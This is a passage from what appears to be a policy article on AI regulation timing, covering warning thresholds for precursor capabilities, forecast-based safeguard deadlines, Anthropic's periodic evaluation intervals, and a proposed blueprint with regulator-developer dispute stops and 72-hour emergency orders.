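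Warning thresholds would give developers more time to prepare. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies list the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. A model that acquired several of these skills would trigger preparation, and one that acquired the dangerous ability would trigger the restriction. OpenAI already works partly this way, since it promises to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But standards bodies are slow, as the EU's late rules for high-risk AI showed. Pistillo suggests that companies agree on a first list through their industry group, which would be faster but would let them choose their own warning thresholds.

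A regulator could also base deadlines on developers' own forecasts. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice, companies would give their best estimates of when risks would materialise, as ranges or probabilities. The regulator could then require safeguards to be ready before the earliest plausible date. Companies would have a reason to give late estimates, but the capability trigger would still apply if a model arrived earlier than forecast, and the regulator could compare past forecasts with what happened.

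Another design uses the calendar to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that includes gains from better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements to models after their main training. If task length doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in a year. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic missed that deadline by three days and then doubled the interval because frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. A law could avoid this trade-off between frequent and careful testing by requiring quick automated tests often and slower expert studies less often.

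ARI's blueprint adds fixed reviews in which the regulator would reassess its computing threshold and minimum standards. Each developer's framework would state which test results or behaviour require a response, and the conditions for stopping work. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or release would stop until they resolved the dispute. Last August, by contrast, OpenAI itself decided which work could continue.

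A review cycle can still be too slow for a sudden danger, so ARI would also let senior officials issue an emergency order that takes effect at once. It would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Developers could object that a temporary halt would be costly even if the government were wrong about the danger. The short limit reduces that cost, but it leaves officials only three days to gather enough evidence to go to court, which is hard unless they have been testing the model all along.
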